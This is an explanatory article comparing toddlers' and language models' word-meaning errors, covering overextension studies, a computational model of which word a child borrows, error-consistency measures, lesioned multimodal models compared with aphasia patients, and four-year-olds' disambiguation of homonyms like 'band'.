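# Children's and Language Models' Word-Sense Errors as Evidence about Understanding

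## Word-sense errors and what they are used to show

A word-sense error is a mistake about what a word or phrase means. Young children make many of them while learning to talk, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make them too. Psychologists have long used children's errors to work out what children know about words. Researchers now use models' errors in the same way and compare them with children's to try to tell whether a model understands the words it produces.

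When a two-year-old points at a squirrel and says "dog", the error alone fits two explanations. The child may think that "dog" covers every small furry animal on four legs, or may see that the squirrel is not a dog but have no word for squirrels yet and use the nearest one.

A model's error can be just as hard to interpret. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) spoiled a set of puns by replacing the word that carried the double meaning. When they replaced "attention" with "ukulele" in one pun, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, still classed the sentence as a pun and supplied an explanation. Five native English speakers judged 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers, some of which had more than one fault. In 66, the explanation needed a meaning that the sentence did not support. In 50, it paired two words that sound too different for wordplay. Only 9 gave a word a meaning that it does not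 have. Mostly, then, GPT-4o got the meanings right but was wrong about the wordplay, which Zangari and Marcuzzo attribute to over-reliance on similarity to familiar puns. Its error on the altered sentence is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the meaning of "ukulele".

### The main kinds of error

Many words have more than one meaning, and these meanings are called word senses. A homonym is a word form with unrelated senses, such as "bat", which can mean a flying animal or a piece of sports equipment. A polysemous word has related senses, as "chicken" does for the animal and its meat. Learners rarely encounter all of a word's senses equally often. The sense a learner hears or reads more often is dominant, and the rarer one is subordinate.

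An idiom is a fixed phrase whose conventional meaning does not follow from its words. To "kick the bucket", for example, means to die. A learner can take an idiom literally, or read an idiom into a phrase that the speaker meant literally. Current models tend to make the second error. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the right meaning for 97.0% of figurative uses in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, but for 35.2% of literal ones.

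Overextension means using or accepting a word for things outside its adult meaning. Underextension means limiting a word to only some of the things it covers, as when a child says "clock" for the one on the wall and for no other clock. Sensible learning can produce overextension. *Logical word learning* describes a computer simulation of how a child might learn kinship terms from examples. Within 5 examples of "uncle", the simulated learner applies the word to everyone in the parents' generation. By 14 examples it has narrowed the word to the men of that generation. Near 33 its use looks adult, although it needs about 45 to reach a concept that would hold in any family. This kind of overextension is evidence that the learner has a rule that is still too broad.

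Identifying an error also requires a right answer, and the right word sense can be hard to settle. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three professional lexicographers recheck the contested items in a standard test, where the task is to choose the dictionary sense that fits a sentence. The lexicographers changed 211 answers in the key and threw out 56 items as unanswerable. Their agreement on the hard items was 0.537, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best models score about 95% against the corrected key. When Philippov and colleagues merged neighbouring senses into broader ones, the experts agreed more often and the models' scores rose too. So a model's confusion of two closely related dictionary senses is weak evidence about its understanding, and confusing the riverside sense of "bank"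 with the institution would be much stronger evidence.

### How children and language models learn words

Children have some knowledge of things before they learn the words for them. *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning* (2023) stresses that they handle objects and deal with people first. They have some grasp that a ball rolls and a box holds things before they can say either word. By about six months they have linked a few words to meanings, according to *Comparing the productive vocabularies of grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus) and young children*, and some point at the food they want before they can ask for it. Adults help by naming what the child is already looking at. They also correct wrong names, but not reliably, and a parent who accepts "dog" for a wolf may prolong the error.

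Children learn all this from a fairly small amount of language. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bigger is not always better* that a child encounters 3 to 7 million words a year, and up to 100 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150,000 times as much.

A language model learns by predicting text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Wilcox and colleagues note that during this stage the model only observes language passively and learns nothing from interaction with others. Developers then train the model further, often using human ratings of its answers, and many current models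 learn from images as well as text.

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers work like map coordinates, but in a space with many more dimensions, where words that occur in similar contexts tend to lie close together. The model starts from the same vector each time "scroll" appears, then changes it layer by layer by mixing in information from the surrounding words. "Scroll" therefore ends up at one point in "The ancient scroll contained sacred texts" and at another in "You need to scroll down to read more", two sentences from the materials of *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026).

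These vectors are the model's representations, internal states that stand for a meaning and guide the use of a word. Programmers don't enter a list of senses, but the vectors still contain some of the structure that linguists describe. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) cites work by Haber and Poesio in which the vectors could be used to predict the difference between homonyms and polysemous words.

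### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a learner knows, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the examples of a student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject and one who knows it but fails because of nerves. To avoid relying on a human notion of knowledge, they also define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions.

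Disagreements about when children acquire an ability are often about the demands of the test. A child who knows a word may still fail a test of it by losing track of long instructions. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in models by comparing easier and harder ways of testing the same ability. The harder methods gave lower scores for analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

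To test grammar, for instance, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes to treat those probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to questions as its performance. Researchers can compare the probabilities only if the developer gives access to them.

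*Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) compares definitions of homonyms at several levels of difficulty. In its opening example, a normal definition lists several senses, while the simplified definition of the same word gives just one. The model can still produce the missing senses, but the request for simple language kept them out of the answer. The wording of a question can also lead to an error. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that Google's automated search answers explained the invented saying "You can't lick a badger twice" as a warning about deceiving the same person again. That interpretation is quite sensible, but the answer was mistaken in treating the saying as real.

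A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests models on deictic words, such as "here" and "that", whose reference shifts with the situation. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with reasoning switched off and 0.942 at the highest reasoning setting. Anyone who had tested it only with reasoning off would have concluded that it could not interpret these words.

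One can blame almost any failure on the test, so that explanation is credible only if someone removes the supposed obstacle and the learner then succeeds, as happened with GPT-5.2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single test can neither establish nor disprove a capacity. It also notes that comparisons of people with models are often unfair because the people get instructions and practice trials, while the models get only the question.

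### Five levels of match

*Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) observes that behaviour remains the main evidence about both children and models, because researchers understand little about the inner workings of either. Wrong answers are especially useful evidence. Two learners can reach the same correct answer in different ways, and the differences tend to show when one of them fails. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) make this case for vision in *Beyond accuracy*. People and image-recognition networks can reach similar accuracy with very different strategies, and comparing their scores does not reveal the difference.

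Two learners' errors can agree at five levels:

1. Same score: they get equally many items right.
2. Same kind of wrong answer: when they fail, they fail in the same way, for example by choosing the dominant sense.
3. Same items failed: they stumble over the same words or sentences.
4. Same response to changed cues: when a researcher alters the sentence, their answers shift together.
5. Same internal cause: the errors come from the same sort of process or representation.

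The invented answers below show how the levels can part. Each sentence uses the subordinate sense of a homonym.

| Sentence | Intended sense | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king gave a ball for his guests. | dance | toy (wrong) | dance |
| They fished from the bank. | riverside | riverside | riverside |
| The seal on the letter was red. | wax stamp | wax stamp | animal (wrong) |
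| She ran her hand over the bark. | skin of a tree | skin of a tree | dog's noise (wrong) |
| The trunk was full of old clothes. | large box | large box | large box |
| The pigs got out of the pen. | enclosure | writing tool (wrong) | enclosure |
| Score | | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

A and B have the same score, and both err by falling back on the dominant sense. But they have no failed item in common. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with a figure they call error consistency. It starts from the share of items on which both learners are right or both are wrong, and corrects that for chance. If the learners' accuracies are p and q, chance alone gives an agreement of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The measure is then

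κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the table, the two agree on 2 of 6 items, or 0.33. Chance agreement is 4/9 + 1/9, or 0.56, so κ is −0.5. A κ of zero would mean that their errors are independent, and 1 that they fail exactly the same items. Six items are far too few for a real study. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the learners are accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that two learners who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent. When Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to pictures of objects, they found similar errors among people and among networks, but consistency between people and networks was close to zero in two of the experiments.

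Testing how a learner responds to changed cues requires contrastive items, in which two cues point to different senses, so the answer shows which cue the learner followed. In "The teacher put the sheep in the pen", the teacher suggests a writing tool and the sheep suggest an enclosure. The spoiled puns work in a similar way. One of the original puns, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", plays on "drag on". Replacing "dragon" with "wyvern" removes the wordplay, though a wyvern is a kind of dragon. The models Zangari and Marcuzzo tested often still found a pun after such changes. GPT-4o, the best of them, correctly rejected only 33% of puns in which a similar-sounding nonsense phrase replaced the key word.

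Internal cause is the hardest level to establish, because behaviour can match even when the internal causes differ. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that follow different procedures but always produce the same output. Similar errors are therefore necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one, let alone a shared representation. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) compares people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, with language models whose internal parts the researchers deliberately disturbed. Some of the errors fell into the same surface categories but came from different internal failures.

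### Three senses of "understanding"

People who disagree about whether a model understands a word often mean different things by "understand". Some mean using the word correctly across situations, which is the easiest sense to test if the test covers enough of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives models questions that people find easy. GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest models of late 2026, scored 94.9% on single tries at its low reasoning setting, but only 74.3% when it had to answer correctly consistently. It is debatable how many situations are enough. One proposal is to look for a keystone set, a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly.

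Others mean an internal representation organised like a competent speaker's, with the two senses of "bat" far apart and the two senses of "chicken" close together. The five levels of match are relevant here because errors are one of the few sources of evidence about that organisation. It is disputed whether understanding requires a humanlike organisation. Millière and Rathkopf think it does not. They argue that a network that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if people add in another way, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would not be. On their view, researchers should look for a method that carries over to new cases.

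The remaining sense is a connection between the word and the things it names. A child who says "dog" at the sight of a squirrel has this connection partly wrong. The connection can exist with very little other understanding of the word. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* mentions two Border Collies, Rico and Chaser, who could fetch objects by name, Rico about 200 and Chaser more than 1,000. Neither feat shows that a dog could understand "ball" in a sentence about a royal dance. A model trained only on text is in nearly the opposite position, since it has processed a great many sentences about balls but has had no contact with one.

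## Toddlers who call a squirrel a dog

Overextension occurs mostly in toddlers. *A computational theory of child overextension* (Ferreira Pinto and Xu, 2020) places it between the ages of about one and two and a half. Some children underextend words first. According to *Logical word learning*, a child around the first birthday may use "blanky" for only one particular blanket. Before turning two, the same child may use "dog" for almost anything with four legs.

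A child who calls many kinds of animals "dog" uses the word for fewer of them with each new animal name they learn. Children take much longer to learn the correct meaning of some other words. In Frank Keil's experiments, which *Logical word learning* reviews, five-year-olds were more likely than nine-year-olds to accept a kindly, unrelated old man as a "grandpa" and to deny that a parent's evil father was one.

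Much of the evidence comes from diaries. In *Overextension in Early Language Development* (1980), Rescorla followed six first-born children from about their first birthday until they were 18 to 20 months old. Each mother wrote down every new word, what the child used it to refer to and what was going on at the time. Rescorla visited every two weeks to go over the notes. On average the children had 10 words at 13.7 months, 50 at 17.3 and 75 at 18.4.

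Rescorla then examined roughly the first 75 words of each child, 445 in all. The children used two thirds of these words only for things that an adult would call by the same name, and overextended the other third. A third is probably an upper limit for these children, because a single odd use was enough for a word to count and Rescorla questioned the mothers repeatedly about odd uses. The sample is also a narrow basis for estimating a general rate, since it included only six children, nearly all with college-educated parents.

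The error was much more common in some groups of words than in others. The children overextended 100% of the letter names they learned, 76% of their vehicle words and 62% of their clothing words, but only 28% of their animal words. Twelve common words, including "car", "shoe", "Dada", "ball", "dog" and "hot", accounted for 37% of all overextended words.

Rescorla sorted the 190 overextended uses by the link between the word's ordinary meaning and the thing the child applied it to. All but two fitted one of these kinds:

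| Link | Share of uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 55% | "truck" for a bus, "apple" for an orange, "Dada" for the mother |
| Likeness across categories | 19% | "comb" for a centipede, "ball" for a round water tank |
| Association | 25% | "doll" for the crib where the doll usually lies, "key" at the front door before the keys are out |

Calling a squirrel "dog" belongs in the first row, but such errors can be hard to classify. Samuelson (2005) discusses a child who called a cat "dog" and points out that cats and dogs share many properties besides a similar shape, so the error alone can't show which similarity the child went by. The last row may contain few, if any, errors about meaning. A child who says "doll" at an empty crib is probably remarking that the doll is missing, and Rescorla thinks a child with more grammar would have said something like "dolly all gone".

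### Three explanations

One explanation is that the child's concept is immature. In the linguist Eve Clark's 1973 version, a child starts with only some of the features that make up a word's meaning. If "dog" means only "has four legs", the child will call a squirrel a dog until they add a feature such as "barks". Some errors do suggest that children learn features one at a time. *Logical word learning* cites research on sibling words among children in Zinacantán, Mexico. At four and five, the children never applied these words to people with different parents, but half of their mistakes were about the person's sex. At eight to ten, they got parents and sex right but still made mistakes about who was older.

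Other uses are hard to explain by missing features. Ferreira Pinto (2019), in *A Computational Theory of Children's Overextension*, retells a classic case from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. A child said "quah" for a duck on a pond, then for water, then for other liquids, including milk in a bottle. The child also used it for a coin with an eagle on it, then for other round objects. Each step makes some sense, but the uses don't all share a feature.

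A second explanation is that the child hasn't learned "squirrel" yet and uses "dog" as a stopgap. Children often overextend a word to things whose names they learn only later. A third explanation is a retrieval slip, in which the child has stored "squirrel" but retrieves "dog" first because it is more familiar.

These accounts predict different responses when the child hears the words. A child whose concept of dogs includes squirrels should accept a squirrel as a "dog". A child who says "dog" only because they haven't yet learned "squirrel" should be unsure what "squirrel" refers to. A child who knows "squirrel" but failed to retrieve it should easily pick out the squirrel on hearing its name.

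Many children fit the last description. Ferreira Pinto and Xu recount that one child in Rescorla's research always found the strawberry when someone said "strawberry", but still called strawberries "apple". Another child in the research picked out an apple on request, then threw it across the room, saying "ball". That child clearly knew the word "apple", and may have been commenting on what one can do with round things.

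Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, tested 99 children in two groups, averaging 1 year 9 months and 2 years 3 months old. They recorded where the children looked, a response that demands less of a toddler than speaking. The children saw puppets and heard "dog", "cat" or "cow". When one of the puppets matched the word, they looked at it more. On other trials no puppet matched, so a child who took "dog" to include cats, for example, could look more at a cat. On these trials the children showed no preference after "dog" or "cat", but they did after "cow". Children who had overextended words in their own speech did not differ in where they looked from those who hadn't. Naigles and Gelman conclude that overextensions in speech are "not diagnostic" of the underlying word meanings.

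Bergelson and Aslin (2017) cite this experiment as evidence that errors in speech need not reflect what a child understands, and add that there is far less evidence for overextension in comprehension than in speech. Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues instead list it among findings of overextension in comprehension, presumably because of the result for "cow". The design could also miss overextension. A child for whom "dog" covered all three animals would have no reason to prefer a cat to a cow when the dog was absent, and might still look first at the dog when it was present because it was the best example.

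A 2002 experiment by McDonough, described by Ferreira Pinto and Xu, compared how well children name things with how well they understand the names. It used 30 nouns for animals, food, vehicles and clothes, of which children usually learn 16 early and 14 late. The children named pictures in one task, and in the other they heard a word and chose among three pictures. They did better at choosing than at naming, and the gap was widest for the late words, although they understood these about as well as comparable early ones. This pattern favours the explanation that they had trouble retrieving words they knew. But they also chose wrongly more often when another picture came from the same category, such as a pig beside a hippo, so some of the meanings were probably still imprecise.

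Part of the gap between comprehension and production comes from the tasks. To choose among three pictures, a child needs to know only enough about "squirrel" to rule out two of them, whereas to name the animal, the child must find one word among all those it has stored. D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, add that a spoken word sounds much the same each time, while the things it names can look very different. They built a small network with one map for sounds and one for sights, 144 units each, and trained it on 20 words. Although the network used the same learned links in both directions, it was better at going from word to object than from object to word.

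The gap between the words children understand and the words they say also varies from child to child. D'Souza and colleagues compared parents' reports on 1,210 typically developing children with reports on 67 children who had Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that weakens visual and spatial abilities. Of the children with Williams syndrome, 47 said more words than typical children who understood the same number. The network produced a similar pattern when the researchers impaired its visual side, which left it with separate memories of individual objects instead of general categories. A small gap therefore does not prove that a child's concepts have developed normally.

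### A model of which word a child borrows

No single explanation covers all of this, and Ferreira Pinto and Xu combined the three in one mathematical model. Given a thing and a child's vocabulary, it predicts which word the child will use. It starts from three measures of how far apart two things are, modelled on Rescorla's three kinds of link:

- Distance in category, from WordNet, a large dictionary database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The formula is 1 − 2N / (N₁ + N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the depths of the two concepts and N is the depth of the lowest category that contains both. In a toy hierarchy with "animal" at level 1, "mammal" and "bird" at level 2 and the animals themselves at level 3, a dog is 0.33 from a squirrel and 0.67 from a duck.
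- Distance in appearance. An image-recognition network turns up to 256 photographs of each thing into vectors, and the model compares the averages.
- Distance in association, from an experiment in which people gave the words that came to mind for each of 12,292 cue words. This measure brings "key" close to "door".

The model combines the three distances as one would combine length, width and height to get a straight line through a room, and converts the result into a similarity:

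d = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)

s = exp(−d² / h)

Two identical things have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between things grows. The number h sets how gradually it falls, and is the only number that Ferreira Pinto and Xu fitted to the data. In the earlier thesis version, Ferreira Pinto also simulated development by increasing the model's sensitivity to distance. As similarity falls more steeply, the model stops extending "dog" to squirrels.

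When the child speaks, the model multiplies each known word's similarity to the thing by the word's frequency in the speech around young children. It then divides by the total for all known words, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p(w | c) = s(c, w) × f(w) / Σ s(c, w′) × f(w′)

Here c is the thing, w is a word, s(c, w) is the similarity between c and what w normally names, f(w) is the word's frequency, and the sum runs over every word w′ in the vocabulary. Frequency stands for ease of retrieval. When the child listens, the word is already given, so frequency drops out and the model compares only the things in view:

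p(c | w) = s(c, w) / Σ s(c′, w)

The invented numbers below are for a child who knows three nouns and sees a squirrel.

| Word | Similarity to a squirrel | Frequency | Product | Probability of saying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.1000 | 77% |
| ball | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.0096 | 7% |
| squirrel | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.0200 | 15% |

This child has the right meaning for "squirrel" but still calls a squirrel "dog" most of the time, because "dog" is 25 times as common. With the same knowledge, a child who hears "squirrel" and sees a squirrel, a dog and a ball has a 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.20 + 0.02), or 82%, chance of choosing the squirrel.

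To test the model, Ferreira Pinto and Xu collected 323 overextended nouns from eight earlier studies, of which 236 had all the data they needed. The model's vocabulary was 317 nouns that children say by the age of 30 months, and its word frequencies came from 1,713 transcripts of young children with their carers. They removed the correct word from the options, since the child had not used it, and had the model rank the rest. The child's actual word was among the top five in 55% of cases, against 12% when they ranked words by frequency alone. Some of the misses were sensible, such as "orange" for a peach, which counted as wrong only because no child in the collection had said it.

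All three kinds of similarity contributed. Ferreira Pinto and Xu scored each version of the model on a scale that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Frequency alone scored 2471. Adding the best single kind of similarity lowered the score to 1817, the best pair to 1646, and all three to 1592. All three without frequency scored 1812, about the same as the best single kind with frequency.

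They then ran the model on McDonough's test without refitting it. Its average probability of giving the right name was 0.68 for early words and 0.30 for late ones. In the listening task, its average probability of choosing the right picture was 0.92 for both sets of words when one of the other pictures came from the same category, and about 1 when neither did. Children show the same pattern, although they make more mistakes in listening than the model.

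The model's success is less independent of Rescorla's work than it may appear, because about half of the recorded errors come from Rescorla's diaries and the model's kinds of similarity follow Rescorla's classification. The hierarchy and the associations, however, come from adults, which Ferreira Pinto and Xu count as a limitation because children may see things differently. But it also means that a child doesn't need an immature concept of squirrels to call one a dog. An adult's sense of what resembles what, combined with a toddler's vocabulary and a preference for common words, would often lead to the same choice.

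### What a machine can misname

A model that takes only text can't make the toddler's error, because the toddler is naming an animal in view and the model receives only words. If the model answers "dog" to a description of a small animal with a bushy tail that buries nuts, it has matched the description to the wrong word, which is more like getting a crossword clue wrong.

Models that also accept images can make this error. In these models, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which a language model processes along with the vectors for words. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed one such model, LLaVA 1.6, the 175 line drawings of the Philadelphia Naming Test, which clinicians use with stroke patients. It missed 17, about 10%. This is weak evidence of overextension because Yang and colleagues accepted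 only the exact word on the answer sheet, so a good synonym would also have counted as a miss. LLaVA 1.6 is also an older open model, well behind the leading systems of 2026.

The comparison that is useful with toddlers would be easy to run on a model like this. A researcher would ask it to name a picture of a squirrel, then to choose the squirrel from several pictures. A model that failed only the first task would be like the child who calls strawberries "apple".

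### New words for new things

Children tend to assume that a new word names something they have no name for yet, a tendency psychologists call mutual exclusivity. A child who sees a dog and a squirrel and hears "squirrel" for the first time will probably take it to mean the squirrel, because the child already has a word for the dog. The tendency appears at around 17 months and grows stronger as children learn more words. It is weaker in bilingual children, who are used to hearing two names for one thing.

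Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, looked for the same tendency in 45 small language models. They came in three sizes, from 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters, and had trained only on transcripts of adults talking to American children, about 4 million words. That is roughly what a child hears in a year. The test compared passages like these:

- there is a book and a cup. this is a …
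- there is a book and a cup. that is a book. this is a …

In the second passage, the book already has its label. A learner that expects each thing to have its own name should now find "book" less likely than before and "cup" more likely. Instead, "book" and its counterparts became more likely on 85% to 100% of items, depending on the model's size and length of training. The effect was weakest in the largest models with the longest training, but even there the repeated word became about 1.8 times as probable on average.

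The models could have learned to predict repetition from their training text, in which parents name the same thing again and again, as in "That's a ball. See the ball?" Each of the nine test nouns had on average a 36% chance of coming up again within three sentences, whereas only 0.06% of sentences contained two of them. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, since the nouns that parents repeated most didn't show the strongest effect.

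When Cacioli tested made-up words, the models sometimes seemed to behave like children, but for a different reason. They favoured the new word on an average of 2.7 of 8 items when the passage included a familiar object, and on 6.0 when it didn't. Mutual exclusivity requires a familiar object to exclude, so it can't explain a preference that grows when that object is removed. Cacioli traces this preference to the vectors, saying that one made-up word in the passage makes other unusual nouns more likely.

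The test may be unfair to a model that cannot see. Someone in a room can point while saying "this" or "that", but in text both words could refer to the book. Cacioli gives a similar explanation, that mutual exclusivity is about matching words to things and these models have no things to match. Some models that also learn from pictures behave more like children. *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024) describes a model trained on spoken words paired with pictures. When it heard a new word, it tended to choose the unfamiliar object, most strongly when its visual part had been trained beforehand.

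Pictures alone may not be enough to produce mutual exclusivity. *Deep daxes* (2020) notes that standard neural networks tend to connect a new word with something frequent and familiar. Networks in that study showed mutual exclusivity either when the training made words compete or when the network reasoned about what else a speaker could have said. Cacioli also cites a 2025 test in which leading image-and-text models showed only weak mutual exclusivity. The evidence that pictures matter comes from comparing different models in different studies, and none of these studies added pictures to one model while keeping everything else the same. Cacioli doesn't rule out that far larger text-only models would behave differently.

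### Stroke patients and damaged models

Adults with aphasia also misname pictures, although most of them knew the words for decades before their stroke. Yang and colleagues damaged LLaVA to see whether it would make the same errors as 278 stroke survivors with aphasia. They left the image encoder intact and used only the 158 drawings that the undamaged model had named correctly. In each run, they picked one of the 40 layers in the language part and multiplied the weights of a chosen share of its units by random noise of a chosen strength. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share and noise strength, with 50 random draws for each, which produced 200,000 damaged versions.

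A classifier sorted the answers into seven types. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is an error of meaning, "buttercup" is an error of sound, and "dragonfly" is both. "Table" is unrelated, and "flitterfly" is not a word. The other two types are the correct answer and no valid answer. A toddler's "dog" for a squirrel would be an error of meaning, like the damaged model's "corn" for a picture of peas.

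For 97.8% of the patients, at least one damaged version came close to the patient's counts in six or more of the seven types, and for 79.5% in all seven. A count was close if it differed from the patient's by no more than a person's results vary from one sitting to the next. These figures are high in large part because Yang and colleagues took the best of 200,000 runs for each patient. When they used the median over the random draws instead, the share with six or more matches fell to 55.8%.

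In another check, the researchers drew only five damaged versions per patient. For 34.9% of patients, at least one of the five matched the patient on six or more types of error. The figure was 25.8% for artificial results in which each type of error was as common as before but varied independently of the others. The damage therefore does produce humanlike combinations of errors, but only moderately more often than random combination does.

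The model matches the patients least well on errors of sound. On average, the patients gave a similar-sounding real word for 20 of the 175 pictures and a word related only in meaning for 7. Errors of sound made up about 38% of answers in the patients most prone to them, but at most 8.4% in the model, in its most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues explain that the model doesn't look up words by their sound, so when damage disrupts its choice of word, it tends to produce a non-word. They also cite a study by Roll and others, who damaged five text-only models and found symptoms largely unlike human aphasia.

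All of these matches are in the number of errors of each type, not in which pictures caused them, so they reach only the first two of the five levels of match.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* tries to connect such errors with places in the brain. Its researchers used data from stroke patients to build a formula that predicts which brain regions a stroke damaged from the person's errors alone. They then applied the formula to the errors of disturbed versions of LLaVA, and compared the predicted damage with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar. The two agreed better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions. But because the formula uses only errors, it will predict damage to similar brain regions whenever a model's errors resemble a patient's, whatever happened inside the model.

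In a follow-up, *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained another network to infer the damage settings from a damaged model's answers. It identified the exact layer in 14.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and came within five layers in 77.6%. When the researchers applied the inferred damage to an undamaged copy of LLaVA, the new errors closely resembled the original ones in 81.4% of cases. There was no detectable difference in that rate between cases where the network had identified the right layer and cases where it had not.

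The amount of damage mattered more than its location. In a repeat of the experiment, 79.9% of the copies made errors close to the original ones. The share fell to 62.8% when the researchers substituted a random layer, and to 42.4% when they substituted an average amount of damage. So even in a single network, where the researchers had set the damage themselves, different damage could produce nearly the same errors.

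### What "dog" reveals on its own

A toddler, a stroke patient and a damaged model could each be shown a picture of a squirrel and answer "dog". Because "dog" is closer to the right word than "table" would be, each has probably still connected the picture with animals. But we can't tell from the answer whether they never learned the word "squirrel", know it but can't easily retrieve it, or have lost it.

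Listening tests help show whether a toddler who calls a squirrel a dog has misunderstood the word or just failed to retrieve the right one. Stroke patients need these tests too, because naming and understanding can fail separately. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 382 stroke survivors in which naming tests alone missed about 37% of the patients who had trouble with repetition and comprehension. Their own experiments on LLaVA tested only naming. If a damaged copy of the model that calls a squirrel "dog" could still pick out the squirrel from several pictures when given the word "squirrel", its error would resemble a child's retrieval slip. If it chose the dog, the damage would also have affected the link between the word and the animal.

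## Four-year-olds and 45 language models choosing between two kinds of band

A toddler who calls a squirrel "dog" is still learning which word goes with which animal. By the age of four, children also know many words with two meanings, such as "band", which can mean a loop of elastic or a music group. Often only the rest of the sentence shows which meaning the speaker intends. Language models have to resolve the same ambiguity, and a model that has never processed a picture can still attempt it, so the comparison with children is fairer here than it is for naming animals.

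The most direct comparison, *Comparing Children and Large Language Models in Word Sense Disambiguation* (Cabiddu, Nikolaus and Fourtassi, 2023), tested 45 small models on stories that psychologists had written for four-year-olds.

### The stories

The child hears a very short story with an ambiguous word at or near the end, then chooses which of four pictures goes with the word. For "band", one picture shows an elastic band and another shows a music group. The other two are distractors, such as a sock and a sports team.

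*ChiSense-12* (Cabiddu, Bott and colleagues, 2022) contains 15,581 sentences that adults said to children under five. Each sentence includes one of 12 ambiguous words, labelled by sense to find out which sense is dominant for children. "Band" meant the elastic kind 178 times and the musical kind 58 times. The imbalance was smallest for "glasses", which meant the kind people wear 52% of the time, and largest for "flower", which made up 91% of the combined uses of "flower" and "flour".

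In *Top-down influence in young children's linguistic ambiguity resolution*, Rabagliati, Pylkkänen and Marcus (2013) controlled for vocabulary, because children can't choose a meaning they don't know. Older research had suggested that children are very bad at subordinate senses. In a 1983 study that the paper mentions, they got fewer than 20% right, but the words included "hare", as opposed to "hair", which some children may not have known.

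The table gives an example of each type of story. The percentages show how often the children chose the dominant sense, averaged over all the words in an experiment.

| Opening | Ending that fits the elastic band | Ending that fits the music group | Dominant sense chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora looked in her drawer / Dora heard some music. | The band was cool. | The band was cool. | 79% / 33% |
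| Dora was in her room. | She stretched the band, which was cool. | She listened to the band, which was cool. | 81% / 38% |
| Elmo and his class were singing songs. | The teacher could play music with anything, even a band. | The teacher could play music with anyone, even a band. | 39% / 21% |
| Sophia listened to some music. | Then she twisted a band. | Then she played in a band. | 62% / 26% |
| Sophia listened to some music. | Then she got a band. | Then she played in a band. | 60% / 26% |

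In the first two rows, all the cues in a story agree, and the children usually chose the right sense. They may have worked out that people stretch objects and not musicians, or they may have heard "stretch" near elastic bands before and relied on that association.

Rabagliati and colleagues compared the children's choices with those of a program that used only associations and the frequency of each sense. Cabiddu (2023) reports in *The Role of Chunking and Analogy in Early Vocabulary Acquisition and Processing* that the correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Associations therefore explain some of the children's choices, but far from all of them.

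### Association against plausibility

The last three rows contain contrastive items. Singing and songs suggest a music group, but if the teacher can play music with "anything", the band is more likely to be an object. The children chose the object in 39% of these stories, compared with 21% when the ending said "anyone". So they usually followed the association, although the plausibility of the whole story had some influence. Adults rely on plausibility much more. If Kermit is nervous about the animals in a dark cave and carries a big bat, adults think of the kind you swing, even though caves and animals suggest the flying kind.

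Children have similar trouble with ambiguous grammar. Rabagliati and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged three years and eight months heard phrases such as "chop the tree with the leaves". 60% of the time, they took this to mean that they should use the leaves to chop, presumably because "chop" so often comes with a tool.

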